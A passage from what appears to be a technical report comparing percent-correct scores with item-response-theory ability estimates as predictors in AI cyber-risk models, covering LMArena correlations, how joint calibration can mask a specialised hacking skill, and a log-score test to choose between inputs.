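They estimated these for 70 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. For the 40 that also appeared on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of responses, they correlated each score with the leaderboard's ranking.

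| Score | Rank correlation with LMArena |
|---|---|
| Percent correct on MMLU | 0.809 |
| Percent correct on CSQA, a test of common sense | 0.615 |
| Percent correct on C-Eval, a test in Chinese | 0.812 |
| General ability from all three | 0.836 |

General ability had the highest correlation, but the comparison is unfair because general ability used three benchmarks and each of the other measures used one. The comparison omits the natural alternative, the average percent correct over all three. With 40 models, a correlation of about 0.8 also has a standard error of roughly 0.06, more than twice general ability's lead of 0.024. Liao and colleagues claim only that ability might align better with human judgement.

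None of these comparisons used results from uplift trials (which measure how much better people perform a task with AI help), cyber ranges (simulated networks for practice attacks) or real incidents. With 100 random items from HellaSwag, ability predicted models' ranks on WinoGrande with an average error of 5.0 places, compared with 12.9 for percent correct. Even a difference this large is weak evidence that ability would better predict a criminal group's success.

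### How a general ability can hide a dangerous skill

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* also tested calibrating all six benchmarks together with a single ability. During the training of one model, Amber-6.7B, percent correct on TruthfulQA fell, but the ability estimate rose because the joint calibration emphasised the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. The paper went back to a separate ability for each benchmark.

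The same could happen in a harm estimate if an analyst calibrates a few hacking tasks together with thousands of general questions. Tasks that generally capable models solve will get high discriminations, while tasks that only specialised models solve will get low ones and barely affect the ability estimate, even though they may resemble a real attack most closely. A model trained for hacking would then look less dangerous than it is.

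An average of percent correct over many benchmarks can also hide a skill, because the other items outnumber the relevant ones. The remedy for both inputs is to score the relevant skill separately. One way to do this is with the offsets in LEGO-IRT, which measure how far a model's ability on each benchmark departs from its general level. The method pulls the offsets towards zero unless the data support them. On a benchmark with few tasks, this protects against chance results but may also understate a real specialisation.

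### A test that could decide between the inputs

A direct test would use each input to predict the outcomes that the risk model needs. The experiments suggested earlier for separating ability from effort could supply these outcomes, provided that people of similar skill used several language models. A cyber range could provide similar data for AI agents working alone. The test should also include inputs other than ability and percent correct, because each input implies a different prediction about which models will succeed.

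| Input | Where it should predict best if the argument for it is right |
|---|---|
| Percent correct | Complete tests with few models available for calibration |
| Ability | Models that took different items or score near the ceiling |
| Profile of domain abilities | Models with special training in programming or hacking |
| Hardest-task score | Attacks that depend on one difficult step |
| Release date | Everywhere, if all the inputs only track general progress |

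Release date is a useful control, since an input can appear to predict attacks well merely because both improve over time.

The analyst fits a link function for each input on some of the language models and predicts p for the others. The link functions must be equally flexible, since otherwise one input could predict better only because its curve was more flexible. The analyst must calibrate the items without the held-out models and should keep related models on the same side of the split. Fitting on older models and predicting p for newer ones comes closest to how analysts will use the result.

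The log score measures how good the predictions are. For one attempt, where x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is

x log p + (1 − x) log(1 − p)

Each input's total is the sum of its log scores over all the attempts, and the input with the total nearest to zero is best. Suppose 12 of 20 attempts with a held-out model succeed. If percent correct predicted 0.45 and ability predicted 0.55, their totals are −14.4 and −13.6, so ability scores better by 0.8. The log score penalises false certainty heavily, so an input that predicted 0.01 for an attempt that succeeded would score −4.6 on that attempt alone. This is another reason to average p over the plausible abilities when ability is uncertain.

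When percent correct and ability give similar predictions, an evaluator needs a very large trial to tell which predicts better. Models X and Y both scored 60% on the five-item test, so a link function over percent correct must give them the same value, for example 0.38. The curve over ability gave 0.33 for X and 0.43 for Y. Even if the ability values were exactly right, the evaluator would need about 1,500 independent attempts before ability's expected lead over percent correct reached two standard errors. If the two inputs instead predicted 0.30 and 0.60 for a model, and 0.60 was right, about 40 attempts would be enough.

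Evaluators should therefore pick models for which ability and percent correct lead to the most different predictions, such as a small model tuned for hacking, a model near the benchmark's ceiling, or two models with very different results on the hard tasks. They also need many such models, because 40 attempts with one model show only which prediction was better for that model. They should calculate the margin of error on the difference in log scores by resampling model families, not single attempts. If percent correct predicts as well as ability within that margin, an analyst with complete test results has no reason to calibrate items for the link function.
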